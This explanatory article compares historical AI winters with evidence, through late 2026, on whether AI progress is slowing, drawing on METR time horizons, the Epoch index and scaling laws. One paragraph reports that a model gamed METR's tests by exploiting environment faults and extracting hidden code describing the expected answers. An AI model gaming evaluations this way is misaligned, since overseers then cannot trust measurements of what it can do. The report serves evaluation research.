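# Will AI progress slow into a new AI winter, and how transformative would AGI still be?

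## What is an AI winter, and what would count as one now?

An AI winter is a lasting collapse in funding for artificial intelligence (AI) and interest in it, after the field fails to deliver what its advocates promised. Most historians count two. The first ran from about 1974 to 1980, when government agencies in the United States and Britain lost patience with the research they were funding. The second began in 1987, when the market collapsed for commercial AI software and the special computers that ran it. Funding and interest have grown again since about 2012, on a far larger scale, and people talk of a third winter whenever new models disappoint or technology shares fall.

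An AI winter is a fall in funding and attention, whereas slowdowns and stalls concern what AI systems can do. In a slowdown, systems keep improving but at a lower rate than in recent years, and in a stall they stay roughly where they are for years. Many writers conflate winters with these changes in capability. Sparks (2024), in *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown*, described a winter as a period of relative technological stagnation. He was writing after press reports that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, did not reliably outperform GPT-4, and he warned of a third winter unless developers found a new approach. Investors kept funding AI, and capability measures kept rising over the next two years. Defining a winter as stagnation leaves no way to ask whether funding could disappear while the technology improves, or continue while the technology stalls, and something like each has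 happened before.

Past AI winters mostly followed the same steps. Researchers promise a result, sponsors fund the work, and the result does not come. A sponsor then asks for a review, the reviewers are harsh, the funding stops, and people leave for other work. A writer for Technology's Stories, who traces AI's first two booms from 1956 to 1996 through the promises people made, points out that a promise commits its maker to a future course of action. Sponsors can then hold researchers to that commitment. Hans Moravec, an AI researcher of the period, thought the process reinforced itself because colleagues who had promised too much in one proposal felt they could not promise less in the next.

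### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating 49 selected Russian sentences into English with a vocabulary of 250 words. Newspapers covered it enthusiastically. For about a decade, the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency paid for projects to translate Russian documents automatically. In April 1964, the agencies' joint group set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, to review the work they had funded.

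The committee's choice of standard caused much of the damage. It could have defended the work as basic science or as a route to cheaper and better translation, and Hutchins (1996) recounts in *ALPAC* that it decided to judge the work only as the latter.

Machine translation did worse than human translation by that standard. ALPAC (1966) cited a test in which people read the same Russian documents in raw machine translation or human translation. With the machine's version of physics texts, readers were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Correcting the output by hand narrowed the gap but took time. The average document that went through the Air Force's system took 109 days, while outside contractors usually needed 65 days plus 1.3 days for every 1,000 words. There were also more human translators available than the government could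 use. "There is no emergency in the field of translation," the committee wrote. The availability of cheap human translators seems to have hurt machine translation about as much as the poor quality of its output did.

The National Academies report's chapter on the wider field, *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, puts the cost at about $20 million over ten years, more than the government spent on translation in a year. Hutchins went through the appendix and thought $12–13 million was more accurate for American work on machine translation, because the total included computer equipment and some linguistics that had little to do with it.

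Substantial American funding then stopped for some twenty years. Nelson (1967), reporting in *Science*, found only a few institutions that still had projects. But sponsors were already withdrawing when the committee met, and its review made the withdrawal easier to justify and hard to reverse. According to Hutchins, the projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan had ended in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, and Georgetown, the committee's main example, had received no funding after 1963. Work continued at Wayne State University until 1972 and at the University of Texas until 1975.

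Machine translation before 1966 also looks like a case of funding without progress, but ALPAC's comparison of old and new output can't establish that. The committee printed recent output from four systems and remarked that the sentences from a 1954 demonstration read better. Hutchins objects that the demonstration was small and built for a fixed list of sentences, while the later systems were general and worked on text nobody had prepared for them. His objection is fair, because the later systems were attempting something much harder. The comparison does show how little the sponsors had learned about useful translation from a polished demonstration.

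### The Lighthill report

Britain followed in 1973. The Science Research Council was the main funder of scientific research in British universities, according to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. It was receiving more and more applications for AI work, and Edinburgh, one of the two main centres, also wanted an expensive American computer. The council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI, for an outsider's view.

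Lighthill's survey was published with comments from other scientists in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He divided the field into advanced automation, computer studies of the brain, and a "bridge" between them, which was mostly building robots. He granted that the first two had produced some respectable results, though fewer than researchers had hoped, and he doubted that the bridge work supported either of them. He also noted that in 1972 respected scientists were still writing to him about the prospect of machines with all-purpose, human-scale intelligence in the 1980s.

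His technical argument was that programs that solve problems by searching through possibilities face a combinatorial explosion, because the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. If each step offers ten choices, a ten-step plan has ten billion versions, and a computer ten times faster can look only one step further ahead. Lighthill thought the programs that worked, such as one that inferred chemical structures from laboratory measurements, did so because programmers had built in a great deal of human knowledge about a narrow subject. He concluded that more computing power alone would not make general methods powerful.

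The review's independence is open to question. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that the council had steered him early on. Agar also traces Lighthill's criticisms to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Lighthill spent 39 days on the review and charged £491.40.

According to Bushell's *Brain boxes* (2025), British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly after Lighthill's report, and the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade, until a review meeting in September 1982 led to new money under the government's Alvey programme. Researchers also left Edinburgh, though not always because of the cuts. Richard Gregory, one of the group's founding figures, had already gone to Bristol in 1970 with a grant from another council. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who moved to Sussex in 1974, had sided with Lighthill, and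 his department had been quarrelling over administration and computer time for years. At Sussex he developed computer vision algorithms that, in Bushell's account, underlie much of today's image recognition.

It is harder to say whether American AI went through a winter in the 1970s. The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), had been the biggest funder of computing projects in the 1960s. A 1969 law then required it to fund work with a direct military purpose, and in 1974 it cancelled a speech-recognition contract worth $3 million a year at Carnegie Mellon University, whose system understood spoken English only if the words came in a particular order. By then money for AI projects was hard to find. But the historian Thomas Haigh found that membership of the main professional group for AI grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, which suggests the field was not collapsing. *How the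 AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, goes further and argues that the winter of the 1970s never happened and that the real one came in the late 1980s. Membership is a measure of interest and poor evidence about budgets, so a few famous laboratories could have lost their grants while the field grew. In that case, America in the 1970s would have had a funding cut without the loss of interest that "winter" implies.

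### The 1984 panel and the collapse of 1987

The phrase "AI winter" came into use during a boom in AI. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel on whether expectations had risen too high, held at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Drew McDermott of Yale opened the panel by describing a worst case for five years ahead, in which the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative fails because its autonomous vehicles do not work, Japan gives up its rival Fifth Generation computer project, every start-up goes under, the large companies lose interest, and researchers hurriedly rename their projects. He did not think this was likely. He said the condition was "called the 'AI Winter' by some", so the phrase, modelled on "nuclear winter", was already in use. Sparks, like many others, credits it to Roger Schank,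 who was on the panel, and Marvin Minsky, who was not.

Schank, also of Yale, described how such a collapse might happen. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had little exposure to the subject. The groups would disappoint, company presidents would complain to officials at the level of the Secretary of Defense, and the government would withdraw research funding after companies withdrew theirs. He thought newspaper coverage was irrelevant. Ron Ohlander of DARPA was calmer. He told the audience that government funding was hard to start but, once started, was likely to continue for a while.

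The boom centred on expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if-then rules. The best known, XCON, worked out the parts needed for customers' computer orders at Digital Equipment Corporation and saved the company an estimated $40 million over six years. By 1985 companies were spending over a billion dollars a year on AI, much of it on expert systems, and firms such as Symbolics were selling Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp, the language most of this software was written in.

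In 1987 the market for Lisp machines collapsed. General-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems and others could by then do the same work for much less money, and an industry worth half a billion dollars a year disappeared within about a year. Expert systems lasted a little longer, but they were costly to update, could not learn, and made absurd mistakes on cases their developers had not foreseen. By the early 1990s even XCON was too expensive to maintain. Government funding fell too, despite Ohlander's expectation. The Strategic Computing Initiative had spent $100 million on 92 projects by 1985, but in 1987 Jack Schwartz took over the DARPA office responsible for it, dismissed expert systems as clever programming, and cut AI funding deeply. Japan's project, with a budget of $850 million, ended in 1992 well short of its goals.

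Cheaper computers set off this winter by making the Lisp machine pointless, whereas committees' criticism had set off the earlier cuts. In that sense, technical progress helped cause the crash. Funding collapsed, but research continued and capabilities improved slowly, mostly under names other than AI. The revival of neural networks, the ancestors of today's models, had begun in the mid-1980s and continued after the bust. By 2001, speech recognition, which DARPA had given up on in 1974, was a $4 billion market using techniques from the Carnegie Mellon work.

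### Who paid then, and who pays now

In the 1960s and early 1970s, a few officials at ARPA, or a single council in Britain, could decide whether a line of AI research continued. Today the money for the most expensive work comes from large technology companies, from lenders and investors who help them build data centres, and increasingly from customers who pay to use the models. Estimates in August 2025 put that year's investment by the large technology companies at $364 billion. The whole American machine-translation programme cost a tiny fraction of that, even after adjusting for inflation.

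A reviewer like Lighthill therefore could not do the same harm today. No one reviewer can block funding for several rival companies, and a firm that uses a tool every day has a reason to keep paying for it, which the Air Force lacked when it waited 109 days for a translation.

But the difference shows less than optimists sometimes claim. The buyers of Lisp machines were paying customers too, and they left within a year when something cheaper appeared. Private backers also watch each other and the same share prices and interest rates, so even those who invested independently can all stop at once. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* compares the expert-systems boom with the present one and notes that busts that begin with commercial disappointment go on to reduce research funding. A budget of hundreds of billions of dollars also needs a matching income eventually, whereas a government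 agency could fund a small research programme for years without expecting it to earn anything.

### How money turns into a better model

Whether a loss of funding would also stop progress depends on how developers make frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given date. A frontier model is essentially a very large collection of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Compute is the amount of computation used to train or run the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is one arithmetic step on numbers with decimal places.

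In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts what comes next in a stretch of text, and a procedure then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. This repeats over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Ten thousand chips that each sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second would take about a week.

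Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, often ones whose results a computer can check, such as solving a mathematics problem or writing a program that passes certain tests. Training then makes the kinds of attempts that succeeded more likely. This stage also uses a lot of compute, since the model may have to try each task many times.

Running the finished model also takes compute each time someone asks it something. Developers can often get better answers by letting the model write out its intermediate steps at length first, but this takes more compute. Customers pay to use the finished model, so developers may want the same chips both to earn money now and to train the next model.

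A scaling law is a measured regularity that relates a model's error to its size and the compute and data used to train it. Broadly, when developers increase all three together, the pretraining error above some floor falls by about the same proportion for each tenfold increase in compute. The floor exists because no model can predict text perfectly. If the proportion is 10 per cent, ten times the compute leaves 90 per cent of the original error above the floor, a hundred times leaves 81 per cent and a thousand times leaves 73 per cent. This awkwardly resembles Lighthill's combinatorial explosion, in which making a machine ten times faster also gained one more step. So far, each step in scaling has been useful enough for somebody to pay for the next.

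The law is an observation about past models and could fail for larger ones. It also describes only errors in predicting text, not how much a given fall in error improves a model's skill at, say, legal work. Steady improvement from scale alone requires spending to keep multiplying, so a collapse of funding would probably slow progress in frontier capabilities more directly than it did in 1974, when much of the research needed only a few people and a shared computer. Progress need not stop, because algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reach the same capability with less compute, can continue on a smaller budget. Existing models would also still run.

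### AGI and transformative AI

Arguments about slowing progress usually assume a goal, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI). One definition of AGI is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. OpenAI's charter defines it instead as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. "Most" makes this standard easier to meet, but "economically valuable" arguably makes it harder, because it includes physical work such as plumbing and nursing. Two forecasters who use different definitions can therefore give dates for AGI that are decades apart and disagree less than it appears.

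AI counts as transformative if it changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some economists and forecasters prefer a numerical threshold, such as world output growing by 20 to 30 per cent a year, up from roughly 3 per cent in recent decades. This is easier to check but narrower, because AI could change politics, war or family life enormously without raising growth that much. Neither definition requires AGI, since a system with large gaps in its abilities might still transform the economy if the things it did well were important enough. An AGI might also transform very little for some time if it were too expensive to run.

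### A test for a new winter

A new AI winter would first require a large, lasting fall in spending. A reasonable threshold is that total spending on AI research, training and data centres drops to half its peak or less and stays there for at least three years. The exact figures are a judgement call, but they are not strict, since funding took almost a decade to return for British AI and about two decades for American machine translation.

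Most of the companies, lenders and customers that now pay for AI would also have to cut back. One laboratory going bankrupt and losing its users to a competitor would not count as a winter. Interest in AI would have to fade too. Signs of that would include researchers and students choosing other fields, start-ups closing without new ones replacing them, and firms cancelling AI tools they had been using.

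Finally, the decline would not count if money had only moved from language models to another kind of AI, or to the same kind under a new name. Phillips (1999) titled her study of 1980s AI companies *If It Works, It's Not AI*, and after 1987 many researchers did describe the same work as informatics or machine learning.

British AI after 1973 and the expert-systems business after 1987 both meet this test reasonably well. American AI as a whole in the 1970s probably does not, based on Haigh's membership figures. The scare of November 2024 meets none of the criteria. The sharp fall in AI share prices in late 2026 would not qualify by itself; it would be evidence of a winter only if spending then fell too and stayed low. The quality of the models is not part of the test.

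## Has AI progress slowed so far?

As of late 2026, the two measures that best track frontier models over several years had both risen faster since 2024 than before. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of software tasks that models can complete, and the research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. But both measures rely mostly on well-defined tasks that a computer can mark, and figures from inside AI companies show models doing much worse on everyday research work.

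### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR collects self-contained tasks, nearly all in software and research engineering, and has skilled people attempt them. A task's length is the average time taken by those who succeed. If nobody has finished a task, METR estimates how long it would take.

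AI agents, which are models that can use tools and work through a task by themselves, then attempt the same tasks. They usually fail more often as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve to that decline. The chance of success on a task of length t is 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k), where METR chooses h and k to match the model's results. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success.

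A model's 50% and 80% horizons can be far apart. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Between those two points, the odds of success fall by about a third each time the task length doubles. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model works on them.

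The original paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, repeated the exercise with 228 tasks instead of 170, including 31 of eight hours or more instead of 14. The doubling time since 2019 was again 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. A horizon that doubles every 196 days grows less than fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows about seventeenfold. Some of the difference came from the new tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent.

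### How Epoch builds its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks because no single test is useful for long. Today's models get nearly everything right on the tests from GPT-4's time, and GPT-4 would score nearly zero on the tests that challenge models now. Epoch uses a statistical model that gives each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise with capability. Examiners use the same kind of statistical model to compare candidates who sat different exams. Because many AI models have taken overlapping sets of tests, Epoch can estimate all these numbers together and put every model on one scale.

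The units on Epoch's chart are arbitrary, with GPT-5 set at 150, so a score of 165 does not mean "10 per cent better" than GPT-5. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Ramez Naam equates about five points with a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon, as a rule of thumb. At that rate, a steady gain of 14 points a year means a doubling roughly every 130 days. A straight line on Epoch's chart and an exponential curve on METR's can therefore describe the same progress.

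In the table below, the horizons with intervals come from METR's January 2026 release, except the one for Claude Opus 4.6. Its horizon and o1's come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The ECI scores come from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its 2026 page *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon (95% interval) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min (1.6–6.9 min) | 125.8 |
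| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 min | 142.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min (32–106 min) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 h (2–8 h) | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 h (2.8–12.2 h) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h (5–66 h) | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 h | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | – | 167 |
| *Trend* | | *doubles every 131 days since 2023, 89 days since 2024* | *about 14 points a year since September 2024* |

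In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling assumption, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent, so the January values for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 are probably a little high. The wide intervals are a bigger problem. METR needs tasks that a model fails to find the top of that model's range, and Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks.

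Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test environment more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon varied so much with how METR counted these attempts that a single figure would have meant little.

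### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than any in the old set. It also added more open-ended tasks, including some that require the kind of judgement AI researchers use.

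Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that depended on judgement. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score, and the staff found none of them useful. In another, they graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results usefully show what models cannot yet do, but a first measurement cannot show whether their judgement is improving, or how fast. As horizons grow, the hours on METR's chart also depend more on estimates of how long the tasks take people. Even in January, METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest.

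### How long the hard benchmarks lasted

Benchmark designers have also struggled to keep ahead of AI models. Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5 per cent of them. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected version with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the corrected set in September and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* This was fourteen months after the launch, though the 5 and 97.6 per cent scores are for different sets of problems.

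ARC-AGI-2, a collection of visual puzzles, came out in March 2025, when the best systems scored in single digits. In February 2026, Google reported a score of 84.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Deep Think. The next version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, puts models into small unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve. The best score was below 1 per cent when it was released in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July.

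GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same day in September. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and manages what it can see and remember. The score was 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing memory. Only the 62.7 per cent can be fairly compared with earlier models' scores. Comparing the 99.9 with July's 30 would count the effect of better software around the model as two months of progress in the model.

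Benchmarks that models master quickly are weaker evidence of rapid progress than they seem. If most of the problems on a test are about equally hard, a steadily improving model will score almost nothing for a long time, then rise quickly to the maximum. Developers also work towards famous tests. The scores rule out a stall in the skills tested, but they are little evidence of whether the pace has changed, so indexes such as Epoch's are more useful here.

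### The walls of 2024 and 2025

People have announced the end of rapid progress at least twice since GPT-4. In November 2024, they did so after press reports about OpenAI's Orion. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 three months later. By then it had also released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Lee puts o1's horizon at 40 minutes, about ten times GPT-4's. Its successor, o3, reached about two hours, according to METR's January figures.

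Reports that Orion's bigger pretraining run had brought disappointing gains may well have been right. But people were wrong to infer that AI as a whole was slowing, because developers had another way to improve their models that was only starting to produce results. They may not have another method ready the next time gains disappoint.

The second announcement followed GPT-5's release in August 2025, when LessWrong user tdo (2025) posted METR's result in *tdko's Shortform*. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, against 1 hour 50 minutes for the previous best model, and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, up from 20. Another user replied that this was strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress in which, by that user's reading, the 80% horizon would reach four hours by the end of 2025. The same user expected GPT-5 to be the biggest release of the year and did not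 think another model would reach eight times its horizon before January.

They were right about 2025, and Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes in November was hardly an advance. But Naam estimates from METR's chart that Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours in early 2026, so the milestone was late by months rather than years. METR's larger task set also raised the estimate of GPT-5's 50% horizon to 3 hours 34 minutes, so part of the disappointment was due to measurement error.

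Both times, people judged a trend from one release. METR's doubling time was around four months in this period, so a model released a few weeks after its strongest rival will usually look like a small step even if progress hasn't slowed.

### Naam's objection

Naam's November 2026 argument is harder to dismiss because it uses AI companies' own records. He accepts that METR's and Epoch's charts may describe benchmarks correctly, but he objects to people reading them as forecasts of what AI can do at work, and especially of whether AI can take over AI research.

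OpenAI and Google have published how often their agents succeed at tasks of different lengths set by their employees. From these figures, Naam calculates an 80% horizon of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert ECI scores into METR horizons are much longer, at roughly six hours for Google (41 times Naam's figure) and nine hours for OpenAI (33 times). The horizon in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than a hundred times longer than Naam's figures.

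Some gap was to be expected, because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field might finish up to ten times faster. Benchmark tasks are also cleaner than real ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists the differences that METR acknowledges: a computer scores every task, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and few tasks penalize a mistake. But even if expertise accounts for a factor of ten, another factor of three or four remains to be explained, and Naam says the gap is growing. OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* implied.

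Discussing Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a test with a 50 per cent success threshold doesn't measure reliability, which he thinks generative AI lacks. An assistant that fails half the time is useful only if checking its work takes much less effort than doing it.

OpenAI's figures do support Naam on the level of AI capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. In the spring, the best model already succeeded at about half of the METR tasks that take people 16 hours.

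These success rates also rose rapidly, from 23 per cent and 13 per cent in March. Fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two rates, and taking the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. This horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on the benchmarks. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16.

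The 80% values are only a rough guide, because they lie well outside the range of the data and come from a curve fitted to just two points. Still, they suggest how Naam and his opponents can both be reading the evidence correctly. Agents have become much more likely to complete a long task but only slightly more dependable on short ones. Someone who needs the work to be right the first time will therefore notice little progress, even if people who can easily discard failures notice a great deal.

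OpenAI's numbers also depend on what its researchers ask for. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of requests to monitor a training run, 35 per cent of requests to launch one and 25 per cent of requests to write code for the systems that serve finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69 per cent for communication and 43 per cent for building research infrastructure. The average rises without any improvement in the model if researchers hand over more of the easy kinds of work, but it understates progress if they ask for harder work as the models improve. OpenAI warns that the mix of requests may have changed, according to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), and nobody outside the company can tell which effect was larger.

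Measured progress also depends on what counts as success. Fortune (2026) noted that in OpenAI's earlier report, from September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

METR has run a smaller test on real research, which does not depend on a company's choice of tasks. Volunteers in a public contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models the contest's already highly optimised training program and up to $10,000 per run to improve it. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from August 2025, produced no speed-up that survived checking. The newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did better, making the program about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster respectively.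 Human contributors need very roughly $2,500 of working time for each 1 per cent gain, so they were still better value than the models at the full budget.

### Level, rate and change of rate

The level of capability is the least certain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data, allowing for error in the human times. If those times were all too high or all too low by as much as people usually differ from one another, every horizon would be 2.3 times longer or shorter. Counting the people who tried a task and failed would raise horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. Naam's comparison adds a much larger uncertainty about how benchmark hours translate into hours of real work. A statement such as "AI can now do two days' work" is therefore close to meaningless unless it specifies the kind of task and the success rate.

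The rate of growth is more certain than the horizon lengths themselves. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would change the doubling time, for example if METR tended to give its harder tasks to stronger programmers, and METR has not released the data needed to check this. Epoch's index, which uses different tests, has also risen steadily, by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT.

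AI progress was faster after early 2024 than before, but it is much less clear that it sped up again in 2026. METR's doubling time fell by more than half, and Epoch finds that its best score grew about 90 per cent faster after April 2024. Lee points out that the apparent jump with Opus 4.6 in 2026 could be a statistical artefact, because the interval runs from 5 to 66 hours. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. He thinks unreleased models rule this out, based on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that Anthropic's internal index was rising 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

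*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January release, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up too large a share of computing budgets to keep expanding so quickly. Epoch's index shows no such slowdown up to September 2026. The best evidence for one is still Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown slowly, but that finding covers only five months at one company.

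## Why do some researchers expect current methods to stall?

Most researchers who expect a stall accept that AI has improved quickly. Some argue that the improvement came from steps developers cannot repeat much longer, such as multiplying the compute for pretraining. Others argue that language models lack abilities that more of the same training will not give them.

A cautious version of the first argument appeared in November 2026, in the third report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford University study in which a panel of experts assesses the field every five years. The first of the report's twelve takeaways, listed in Smith (2026), *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, is that scaling, meaning ever more compute and data, drove the chief advances of the past five years but "is running into data and compute constraints".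 The panel thinks these limits are moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference-time compute, which is the compute a model uses while it answers. According to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel also expects developers to rely more on better algorithms and longer reasoning, and to build smaller models.

That headline goes further than the panel did. The panel's last takeaway is that the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues, which is not a forecast of a stall. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026) describes a talk in which the panel's chair, Michael Wooldridge, revisited the 2021 panel's predictions and asked why people inside the field had underestimated how far scaling would go.

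### Diminishing returns from pretraining

The scaling law for pretraining has a short formula. If L is the error in predicting text and C is the training compute, then

L = E + A / C^a

E is the error that no model can get below. A / C^a is the reducible error, where A sets its size and the exponent a sets how fast it falls as compute C grows. Multiplying compute by k multiplies the reducible error by k^−a.

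If the exponent a is 0.05, roughly the value researchers measured for early large language models, ten times the compute leaves 10^−0.05, or 0.89, of the reducible error, a cut of about 11 per cent. Halving that error takes k times the compute, where k^−0.05 = 1/2, so k is 2^20, or about a million. If a training run costs $100 million, one that halves the reducible error would cost $100 trillion at the same price per operation, close to what the whole world produces in a year. The answer depends heavily on the exponent, though. With a = 0.1, about a thousand times the compute would be enough.

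The best reply is that L averages over all text, most of which is easy to predict. Suppose one word in a hundred determines whether a piece of reasoning is right. A model could go from missing most of those words to getting most of them right while its average error barely changed. Something like this seems to have happened in 2020 with OpenAI's GPT-3, which was more than ten times larger than any earlier neural network. According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay on that model, many people expected diminishing or even negative returns from the increase in size, but the benefits continued.

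Small reductions in the error rate also help because mistakes compound over a long task, but this effect is too small to explain recent progress. A model with a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each step completes a 100-step task 37 per cent of the time. If that chance falls by 11 per cent, the model succeeds 41 per cent of the time. If the chance of a mistake fell only as fast as the reducible error, the length of task a model completes half the time would grow by about 12 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. METR's time horizons have doubled every few months, so most of that growth must have come from better methods, from reinforcement learning, or from abilities that the average error doesn't reflect.

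Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, separate two claims that people often treat as one. The weak claim, which experiments can test, is that error falls as a power law of compute. The strong claim is that new abilities appear unexpectedly as the error falls. They argue that nobody can falsify the strong claim, because it makes no exact predictions about which abilities will appear or when. They are objecting to the optimists, but pessimists have the same difficulty, because they cannot predict from the power law's exponent alone when models will stop becoming more useful.

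Anyone who applied the formula in 2023 would have expected larger pretraining runs to bring less impressive gains by 2026. The reports about Orion fit that expectation, although other methods kept overall progress going. A better test would compare two models trained by the same method, one with ten times the compute of the other. If the larger one were barely better at difficult work, the case for diminishing returns would be much stronger. Frontier companies probably have such comparisons but do not publish them, and theory is a poor substitute. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), whose author trains models, says that people in the field often understand these matters from practice but not very well in theory.

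### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

In October 2025, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning (RL), which had kept progress going after Orion, had already delivered most of the gains that required little compute. He started from a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The chart shows o1's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rising with the compute used for RL and with the compute used to answer.

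Using about 100 times more compute to answer raised the score from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, while using about 100 times more for RL raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 per cent by RL alone would take 10,000 times the compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3 has a similar slope, with 10,000 times more RL compute raising the score from about 26 to 88 per cent. Ord's rule of thumb is that ten times more RL compute improves the score as much as letting the model reason about three times longer.

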